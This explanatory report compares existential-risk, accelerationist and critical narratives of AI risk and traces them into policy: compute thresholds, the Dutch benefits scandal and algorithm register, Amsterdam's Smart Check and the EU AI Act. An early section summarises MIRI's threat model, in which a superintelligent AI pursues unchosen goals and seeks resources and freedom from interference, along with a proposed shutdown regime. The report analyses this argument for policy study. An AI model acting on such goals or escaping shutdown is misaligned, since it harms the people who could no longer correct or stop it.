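# Competing narratives of AI risk in national policy and the countries that adopted them

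## The three narratives and what it means for one to become policy

Three competing narratives about what artificial intelligence (AI) puts at stake, and what governments should do about it, recur in policy debates. In the existential-risk narrative, advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so preventing that comes first. In the accelerationist narrative, faster AI development is a goal in itself, and regulation is the main danger. In the critical narrative, the risks that matter are harms already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, which are caused by unequal power.

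The ideas are older than today's systems, but they became a matter for heads of government in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in the training of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco then gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, note that this vocabulary spread quickly, with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeating the extinction warning to the European Parliament by September. A speech does not commit a government to act, so finding where such words led to laws, budgets and offices requires a description of each narrative precise enough to identify it and a standard for when it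 has become policy.

### Three representative texts

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, picked one manifesto-like text for each narrative. They compared the texts on the future each describes, the social order each favors, the role each gives to science, and how much room each leaves for people to change course.

Their existential-risk text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that they call the largest and most established organisation in its camp. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at human ability, so human-level systems are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outdoes people at everything. It argues that such a system will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require it, and that its developers will not have chosen those goals.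 They train a neural network instead of designing it, and training corrects the behaviour they can observe without determining what the system ultimately aims for. *The Problem* adds that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response in the near term.

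The argument depends mostly on the step about training. Someone who thinks developers can find and correct bad goals in weaker systems, then apply the lessons to stronger ones, will reach an estimate far below 90%. MIRI replies that the decisive test comes only when a system could actually take over, and that nobody would be left to learn from a failure at that point.

MIRI wants governments to act together to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide. It regards the AI companies' safety work as minimal and often as a way to fend off regulation. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few experts could tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. It also doesn't want the "right" country to build superintelligence first, because it believes superintelligence would destroy whoever builds it. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch"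 by identifying the relevant developers, tracking the hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who orders a shutdown and how.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) fears stagnation. He argues that growth comes from population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can sustain it because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He considers AI the most valuable technology because it is a universal problem solver, and he argues that slowing it will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He trusts entrepreneurs and markets, borrowing the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge that matters is spread among buyers and sellers, so no central planner can have enough of it. To show that everyone gains, he cites William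 Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create and society receives the rest. That estimate doesn't account for harm to people outside the sale, such as someone a faulty system wrongly accuses of fraud.

Andreessen's manifesto doesn't propose a bill, and the policy that follows from it is mostly to remove restrictions. He wants to discard the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm is real. He also dismisses both rival narratives, listing "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as slogans of a single campaign to demoralise society.

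Oldenburg and Papyshev represent the critical narrative with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. DAIR objects to researchers who enter a community, take its data and leave. It trusts the communities that AI usually fails to serve, and it wants to pay their members for taking part in research, as it pays the researchers. It also proposes to study the decision makers and technology elites whom researchers usually don't study. It says it aims to create ways to "refuse, interrogate, and reshape" AI systems. The idea of refusal is distinctive because neither MIRI nor Andreessen treats an ordinary, feasible, profitable system as something a community might decline.

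DAIR's text, however, is a code for doing research and contains no clauses that a legislator could copy. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, comes closer to a policy programme. It calls for assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, investigations into discrimination and the conditions of the workers who train AI, and public control over the balance of power between companies, governments and the people affected.

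Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three narratives are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as fixed unless the world adopts one particular remedy. This seems too strong. MIRI argues that governments can still avert the catastrophe. Andreessen closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch on the future being open. *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, the MacArthur Foundation's page on its grants to DAIR, describes an organisation rooted in the belief that AI is not inevitable. Every warning takes the form "this will happen unless we act", and that does not make every warning fatalistic. A narrower version of the finding holds, and it is more useful for studying policy. Each text offers only one remedy, so a government that fully accepts one of them has little reason to give money or attention to the other two agendas.

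### Race and development framings

Few governments argue for AI the way Andreessen does. Ministers who want more of it usually give other reasons, and those reasons are compatible with a kind of state he rejects.

The most common narrative is the race framing, the claim that a country must lead in AI because a rival will otherwise dominate. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, associates the American version with demands for subsidies, tariffs, and a systematic effort to handicap China's digital capabilities. All of these are market interventions. The group adds that once officials tie AI to national security, they also have a reason to exclude foreigners and to review and license the models of their own companies. Andreessen comes close to this framing in one passage, where he writes that technologically weak democracies lose to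 their autocratic rivals. But he expects strength to come from free markets, and he counts statism and central planning among his enemies. MIRI rejects the framing and asks countries to stop treating AI as a rivalry.

The development framing treats AI mainly as a means to economic growth and better public services. Oldenburg and Papyshev find it in Brazil, whose strategies stress economic modernisation through partnerships between the state and business. They describe China's AI policy as part of its national development plans, which has much in common with this framing. A government that adopts the framing may build data centres, train engineers and pass a regulatory statute under the same plan.

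Public spending on AI and claims to lead the world in it are poor evidence that a government is accelerationist. Its attitude to regulation is a better guide. An accelerationist government objects to regulation in principle, whereas a government racing a rival will readily restrict exports or releases that it thinks would help the rival, and a developmental government accepts rules that serve its plan.

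### Four tests for institutionalisation

A narrative is institutionalised when it moves from speech into rules, budgets and organisations that persist without its first advocates. The work of two scholars from outside the AI debate helps in applying this definition.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, coined the term "sociotechnical imaginary". Oldenburg and Papyshev quote her definition, which begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" and then links those futures to advances in science and technology. Two parts of the definition fit the AI narratives awkwardly. Imaginaries are desirable, but MIRI writes almost entirely about a future to avoid. Imaginaries also already have institutional support, while a manifesto may have no support except from its author. "Narrative" is therefore the safer word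 for the three texts, and "imaginary" for what a narrative may become once a state adopts it.

In *The Politics of Environmental Discourse*, a study of how Britain and the Netherlands argued over acid rain, the political scientist Maarten Hajer distinguishes discourse structuration from discourse institutionalisation. Structuration occurs when people have to argue in a discourse's terms to get a hearing, and institutionalisation when those terms become part of the arrangements and routines of organisations. The first can happen without the second. For example, every minister in a cabinet may speak of catastrophic risk while the inspectors under them check the same things as before.

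Once a narrative has hardened into policy, it tends to reinforce itself. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany in 2022. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the comparison found a lock-in, in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be fulfilled. Kaufmann (2021), who writes on environmental policy as Hajer does, also holds that discourses can keep institutions stable as well as change them.

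From this follow four tests to put to each country.

1. Do official texts state the narrative's own claims? Laws, executive orders and national strategies count here, and speeches count for less. This is the easiest test to pass, since a paragraph about extinction or fairness costs a drafter nothing.
2. Do binding rules follow? A rule needs someone who must obey it and a consequence for disobedience. Voluntary commitments fail this test, however solemn the signing.
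3. Does an organisation exist with staff and money to act on the narrative? A rule without an enforcer can lie idle, and a well-funded office can matter a good deal without any power to compel.
4. Do the rules and organisations survive a change of government? Only then can an observer tell a narrative that has settled into the state from one that a particular leader happened to like.

The tests need to be applied with care. Accelerationism becomes policy when governments remove rules, so a repeal, or a law that bars other authorities from regulating, has to count as a binding rule. The critical narrative may be put into practice by data-protection or equality bodies that predate the AI debate and seldom mention it. In China the ruling party has not changed since 1949, so the fourth test can only be whether a rule outlasts a shift in the leadership's priorities. An organisation can also appear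 to have survived because it kept its name and budget, even though its work has changed.

Passing all four tests would still not show that the narrative caused the policy, because governments also regulate for other reasons, such as a scandal, existing product-safety law, a trade dispute, or a company's lobbying.

### The compute threshold

One idea has travelled the whole distance from argument to rule, and it is simple enough to work through. A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on decimal numbers. For a large language model, engineers estimate the total like this:

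training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

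6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is above the threshold of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and below the threshold of 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order, so it is regulated under the first but not the second. Training it on about 4.1 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion would have put it at the European threshold, while giving it about 1.07 trillion parameters and the same data would have put it at the American one. The arithmetic does not show that danger begins at either threshold.

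The rule assumes that more computation gives more capability, and that more capability gives more potential for harm. Oldenburg and Papyshev criticise the American version on this ground, arguing that it equates scale with danger and reduces governance to technical containment, leaving out labour, economic effects and unpredictable events after release. The rule still has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before training starts, a regulator can check it against hardware and electricity, and only a few companies ever come near the threshold. A threshold also suits a narrative in which the most capable models are the source of danger, and it identifies the same hardware that MIRI wants governments to track. But a duty to report a large training run is far less restrictive than a worldwide ban.

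The threshold is close to useless for the critical narrative. By the same formula, a network with a million parameters that learns to score welfare claimants from a billion pieces of data takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP to train. That is more than a billion times below the European line, yet a family could still lose its income because of its score. Even as a measure of capability, the threshold becomes less reliable over time, because better training methods get more capability from the same computation. The formula also leaves out the computation a model uses after deployment.

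Whether a reader supports compute thresholds will depend mostly on whether they think regulators can safely learn from accidents. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer pilot schemes, continuous monitoring and proper redress for people whom AI has already harmed, and they point out that few victims of AI incidents receive compensation today. Their model is nuclear power, where American regulators revised their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But they concede that people in the existential-risk camp think the first real catastrophe would be the last, in which case rules would have to come before the evidence. They do not settle which view is right.

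### Limits of the scheme

MIRI is at the far end of the existential-risk camp, so its document cannot represent all of it. The document quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as first putting the chance of extinction within 20 years at 10% and later at more than 50%. It also quotes Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, as giving a range of 10% to 90%. People with such views may well prefer testing and safety research to a ban, and a government that funds those things is acting on the existential-risk narrative, even if MIRI would consider those measures hopelessly inadequate.

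The camps also overlap. Loi and colleagues belong on the critical side, yet they say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to ranking risks by multiplying the probability of extinction by a practically endless number of future generations, because even a 1% chance then outweighs any harm to people alive now. They suggest that the two concerns may be connected, since rights violations could erode democracy, and an eroded democracy could fail to coordinate and so be unable to meet an existential threat. They admit that their claim about which risks this method neglects still needs empirical research.

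Classifying people is harder still. Bareis and colleagues write that the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto, which treats "existential risk" as an enemy slogan. The confusion arises because some critical scholars, including Gebru, trace both the hopes and the fears about superintelligence to one family of ideologies. They see two camps, people absorbed by an imagined future and people concerned with the present.

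The Internet Governance Project also starts from two narratives, but its two are safety versus the race with China. It then adds a less ideological third, in which AI is one more part of a global digital market. Adding the race framing to Oldenburg and Papyshev's three narratives makes four. The choice of scheme affects which policies are easy to classify. Rules on welfare algorithms have no obvious place in a scheme of safety versus race. Oldenburg and Papyshev's three don't accommodate most industrial policy well, so the race and development framings are needed alongside them.

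The largest gap, which Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge, is how the narratives reached policy. They found the narratives' assumptions in policy documents but call it unclear whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and they leave that question to future research based on interviews. Their country sketches, each about a paragraph long, therefore show only that what governments did resembles what advocates wrote. A common cause or coincidence could explain the resemblance.

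## Algorithm oversight in the Netherlands after the childcare benefits scandal

How harm led to policy is easier to trace in the Netherlands than in most countries, because a court, a regulator and a parliamentary inquiry each documented part of it. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. About two years later, the state had a public register of algorithms and a unit to coordinate their supervision. Both fit the critical narrative because they respond to harm the state had already done.

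### How the risk model scored parents

About 583,000 Dutch households receive an allowance towards childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance and checks later, which makes fraud easy. Political pressure to catch fraud grew after 2011, and again after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the most detailed account of what the department then did.

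In 2013 the department began using a risk classification model. Staff trained it on past applications, some correct and some incorrect, and it compared each new application with them on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Training produced a scorecard of points for each indicator, and every month the model converted each application's total into a risk score between 0 and 1. One employee said that staff manually checked the 100 highest-scoring applications. The department said that they checked every application above 0.8, topped up with the highest-scoring ones below that. A flagged parent could wait longer for the money and usually had to send in documents. The official doing the check could not see which indicators had produced the score.

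One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, its two values were worth 8 points and minus 1, so two otherwise identical applications could score nine points apart. The department's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk, but that nationality alone could never produce a high score. The regulator found records of the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013. The indicator disappeared because retraining showed that it no longer predicted errors, not because anyone had objected to it.

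Nationality is legitimately relevant to benefits, since a foreigner's entitlement depends on living in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that less intrusive data would have been enough, and that the nationality indicator discriminated without an objective justification.

The regulator found it unlawful for the Tax Authority to keep its records of dual nationality, but it also found that the authority's model treated a Dutch person with a second passport simply as Dutch. Press accounts often focus on dual nationality. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the authority still held such records on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of an allowance.

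The department did use second nationalities in its hunt for organised fraud, which relied on database searches that staff ran by hand. In January 2014, after colleagues had found false tax deductions among 120 to 150 people linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, the department searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits. The results included 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a suspicion about at most 150 people had led the department to search for a whole nationality, and the department's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later, two suspicious identity numbers led the department to search for all 363 Bulgarian applicants.

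The tax authority told the regulator that it used the risk model only to add information to the organised-fraud cases, not to choose them. So the algorithm was one part of the scandal, and officials could discriminate without it, using just a spreadsheet. Later reforms focused so heavily on algorithms that this is easy to overlook.

### The families and the cabinet

*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The accusations left families in debt and pushed some into poverty. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the tax authorities consistently refused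 to explain their decisions, and journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model either.

In July 2017 the tax authority assured the regulator in writing that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not select people for extra checks by nationality. The director withdrew that statement in April 2019. According to a press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in response, two months before a scheduled election. He was back in office a year later with the same four parties.

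The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its handling of dual nationality. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reported that the regulator fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that broke privacy law in six ways. A fine on a ministry mostly moves public money around, so the findings probably mattered more than the sums. The findings rested on general data protection law, so establishing that the state had broken the rules required neither a theory of AI nor a new statute about it.

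### The judgment against SyRI

Almost a year before the cabinet fell, a court ruled against another fraud-detection system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which let the social affairs minister link files from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax authority and the immigration service. The state described its risk model as a set of indicators, each worth points, with more points for the more improbable ones. Anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. The labour inspectorate's analysts then removed false positives and issued "risk reports" on the people who remained. Officials could keep a report for up to two years, and the law did not require them to tell the person about it.

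Human rights and privacy groups sued, and the trade union confederation FNV joined them. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), left open whether the legal basis was clear enough. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing social need, citing the state's uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud.

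The law failed on proportionality, the balance between that aim and the intrusion. The indicators, the model and the data used in each project were secret, so the court could not check whether the model was valid, and a person with a risk report could not contest it. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk that the system would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. The secrecy made it impossible to tell whether anyone had dealt with that risk. The judges also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for SyRI. Each agency judged for itself whether its data was needed, and no independent body reviewed the whole project beforehand.

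The court therefore declared the SyRI provisions not binding. It found that nobody could rule out discrimination by SyRI, but did not find that any had occurred. It refused to order the state to publish the models or destroy the data, left the general power to share data in force, and said that risk profiling does not in itself violate Article 8. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, a human rights commentary, calls the ruling a pioneering example of resistance but criticizes how readily the court accepted the need for fraud detection.

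If secrecy is the main defect, the obvious remedy is disclosure and better safeguards, which a government can adopt without giving up risk scoring.

### An assessment, a register and a coordination unit

The first instrument is a fundamental rights impact assessment for algorithms, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021. Officials planning a system use it to discuss why they want the system, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on its output. They then identify the rights the system affects and weigh any infringement against its aim. In 2022 the lower house passed a motion to make such an assessment compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people, but motions do not bind the government, and the use of IAMA has remained largely a matter of policy rather than law.

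The public algorithm register followed in December 2022. According to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024), it opened with 109 entries and had 291 by February 2024, but most municipalities were absent. It has grown much faster since. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 descriptions from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025.

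| Category on 5 June 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | 41 |
| Impactful algorithms | 653 |
| Other algorithms | 757 |

More than half of the entries describe systems that the publishing bodies placed outside the two serious categories. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, but municipalities such as Gouda and Amstelveen had not joined, and almost none of the regional public health services had.

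Registration rests mostly on political promises, so a municipality that does not register its algorithms fails to meet parliament's expectations more than it breaks a law. According to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the ministries promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of that year after members had complained about slow progress. In another letter to the house, the justice ministry refers to a "registration duty" but lets organisations keep an internal record instead where publication would, for example, harm criminal investigations.

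The third instrument is a unit that the data protection authority opened in January 2023 to coordinate algorithm supervision. The government gave it €1 million for that year, rising to €3.6 million by 2026, which would pay for a few dozen officials at most. It collects signs of harm, publishes regular reports on algorithmic risks and brings the sector regulators together. The unit itself cannot approve or ban a system. When the authority fines an organisation or orders it to stop, it uses the data protection powers it already had. The Dutch supervisors will also help to enforce the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act.

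The Netherlands has mixed results on the tests for institutionalisation. The critical narrative appears in official documents and has a funded organisation behind it. The register has also outlasted its founders, and kept growing under the right-wing coalition that took office in July 2024 and after the election of October 2025. However, most of the binding rules are older than the scandal, which added a set of routines for examining algorithms. This focus on algorithms was a choice, since the same facts could have led only to a gentler benefits law.

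Australia's royal commission into Robodebt, a similar scandal, concentrated on what ministers and officials had known, whereas the best-known Dutch reforms concentrated on the tools. Under Robodebt, which ran from the mid-2010s until 2019, the government spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported, and demanded repayment where the two differed. The method was simple arithmetic, and it was unlawful because many claimants earn irregularly. The commission reported in 2023 and made 57 recommendations. Some concerned automation, including a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Most dealt with the conduct of the public service, such as how departments obtain legal advice and treat claimants.

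### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested the Dutch approach about as fairly as anyone is likely to. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants were finding nothing wrong, and officials wanted to bother fewer people. They also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

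The design avoided the known mistakes. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how it reaches a prediction. It used 15 characteristics, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and stand-ins such as postal codes. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which was a weakness from the start, because if investigators had made more mistakes about one group, the model could learn to repeat those mistakes.

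Fairness has dozens of mathematical definitions, some of which are incompatible. Amsterdam chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The first version of its model failed that test in May 2022. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as Western applicants, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, even though it had not been given nationality or gender. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

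The team then reweighted the training data so that some past cases influenced the model more than others. The team gave less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality whose applications had contained meaningful errors, and more weight to Western applicants with such errors. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and errors. In testing, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were now equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

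From April to July 2023, the city tested the model on real applications, with staff checking every flag. According to another Pulitzer Center page on the project, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city dropped the system after concluding that it was neither fair nor effective enough. The first version had instead been biased against men. Reweighting can balance a model on past cases, but this does not guarantee that it will be balanced for new applicants.

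Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded officials to drop age and several other variables from Smart Check. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that using an algorithm on every application was disproportionate when only about 3% were fraudulent. DAIR wants people to be able to make this kind of refusal, but the city went ahead anyway. It ended Smart Check much later, because of its own measurements.

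People still disagree about the lesson. The Dutch auditing group Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, think governments should not use AI for decisions about welfare recipients at all.

### Whether a register prevents anything

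Critics object that a register documents harm without preventing it, and Smart Check's entry supports their objection. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page marks the system as out of use and lists the assessments it went through, including IAMA. Those assessments did not stop the city from piloting a model that turned out to be biased. The page, last changed in September 2025, also still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than current practice and judges applications better than staff do. It gives no pilot results, so a citizen who relied on it would believe that Amsterdam had abandoned a successful system.

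The algorithm register's other weakness is its coverage. The Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, calculated that after two years public bodies had published only 2% of the estimated number of impactful algorithms, and that ministries accounted for 4% of the entries. The tax authority told the Tweede Kamer in 2025 that it had 84 algorithms in the second of its publication categories and had published 35 entries. The benefits agency, whose model was at the centre of the scandal, was not due to finish publishing until 2026.

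Most discoveries of problems with government algorithms have come from outside official oversight. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained and reconstructed a Rotterdam welfare-fraud model that was biased against women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes how seeming shy to a social worker could raise a person's score. Rotterdam suspended the model. In 2024 the government apologised to students after investigations showed that the education agency's checks on student grants had fallen disproportionately on those with a migration background. In October 2025, *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*, by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, relayed a press report that the data protection authority considered more than 50 of the tax authority's algorithms illegal. The tax authority disputes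 that reading because the regulator wrote only that it "questions" whether they comply. Bits of Freedom thinks the regulator has taken on an advisory role when it should be enforcing the law.

Defenders of registers answer that nobody can supervise systems that haven't been counted. The Open State Foundation criticises the register but wants it improved rather than abolished, and points out that public bodies often lack knowledge of and control over their own algorithms. Filling in the register has at least made them look for the algorithms they use. The justice ministry reported that all its organisations had completed their inventories. A public entry also meets part of the objection in the SyRI case, since people can hardly contest a score if they don't know that the scoring exists.

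This is a reasonable defence of the register as a list, but it does little to show that the register works as a safeguard. The journalists who checked Smart Check needed the model itself and data on real applicants, which they got through a public records request.

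## Two ideas of risk in the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes models that score welfare applicants, like the models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam, as high-risk systems. Agencies that use them will therefore have legal duties, whereas the Dutch reforms relied mostly on policy. The Act also requires OpenAI to assess whether people could lose control of its most advanced models. The two sets of rules date from different periods and start from different ideas of risk. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the rules on uses of AI in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, worked out the rules on general-purpose models while negotiating the text in 2022 and 2023.

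### Rules for uses of AI

The Commission based its proposal on the EU's system for making products such as lifts and toys safe. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies this system as the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers state essential requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into detailed "harmonised standards". Industry experts do much of the work in these bodies. If a manufacturer follows the standards, its product is presumed lawful. The manufacturer checks the product, sometimes with an outside inspector, and can then sell it throughout the EU. National authorities monitor the market afterwards.

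The requirements for AI cover risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies by their intended purpose. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose in one of eight listed areas, including recruitment, education, policing, migration and access to public benefits. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Most other AI systems are subject to only light transparency requirements or none.

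The list of areas owes more to fundamental rights than to product safety, since a biased hiring tool doesn't physically injure anyone. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, trace this part of the Act to ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote in 2019. The group started from respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, and also wanted developers to assess the environmental impact of their systems. Oleart and Flores Moleón find that the Act contains almost nothing about that impact or about the people who label training data.

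So the Act adopts only part of the critical narrative. It protects people from discriminatory or faulty systems but does not address the unequal power that critical scholars blame for the harm. Its list of bans comes closest to DAIR's idea of refusal, but the civil liberties group Liberties considers the list full of loopholes. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

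Parliament later added a duty for public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act therefore requires roughly what the Dutch IAMA does as a matter of policy. But rights are hard to turn into technical standards. In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that standards can answer the legal and political questions behind the requirements, and reports that time, complexity and the dominance of industry keep civil society groups out of the committees that write the standards.

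### What organisations wanted before ChatGPT

In a 2023 article, the political scientist Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft Act. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Each type of organisation framed the problems in its own way. Respondents also disagreed with the lawmakers about which features of AI should matter for regulation and what form legal oversight should take.

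Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, examined 505 submissions to a consultation that the Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. They assumed that the main conflict was between promoting innovation and protecting people. Companies and business associations were less worried about AI than campaign groups, trade unions and research institutes were, and wanted laxer rules. This gap was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry, but every type of organisation supported some mandatory requirements.

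Tallberg and colleagues use a single scale, which can make two organisations look like allies when they want strict rules for unrelated reasons. Bakiner's approach brings out such differences. Both studies show that the 2021 proposal grew out of an argument between business and rights advocates, in which extinction was at most a marginal subject. Because they use submissions from before the release of ChatGPT, they cannot show who was responsible for the rules on general-purpose models.

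### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The proposal classified a system by its intended purpose, but a model that can write a poem, screen a job application or produce computer code has no single purpose. This gap was obvious to specialists. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* describes the new provisions as a response to it, because general-purpose models could have fallen outside a product law written for systems with a specific use. The first reason for regulating these models was therefore technical and did not depend on any belief about superintelligence.

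In its 2021 response to the draft, the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the letter calling for a pause, had already asked the EU to cover such systems. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed including them. In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the Council adopted a position that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to them and left the Commission to settle the details later. Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

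Parliament had support from people who agree on little else. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, published a brief urging the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. Its more than 50 signatories, including Timnit Gebru, feared that large developers would otherwise pass all responsibility to the companies using their models. The Future of Life Institute made much the same demand out of concern about advanced AI rather than about power. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the rules, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

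In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lies in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate applications. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the models. Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and follow codes of conduct. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could introduce them later if developers kept breaking the codes.

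Two European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, stood to benefit from the French, German and Italian governments' opposition to the model rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigned against the rules. The governments' joint paper was more than lobbying, though, because it defended the principle behind the Commission's original proposal. The three governments were willing to regulate a hiring tool, but they objected to regulating a model before anyone had chosen a use for it.

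The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties with fines, while the three governments got a narrow scope for the heaviest duties and a central place for codes, which developers can follow to show that they comply. All providers of general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission said that month that this category included GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The three governments presumably found strict rules for two American companies easier to accept than strict rules for Mistral.

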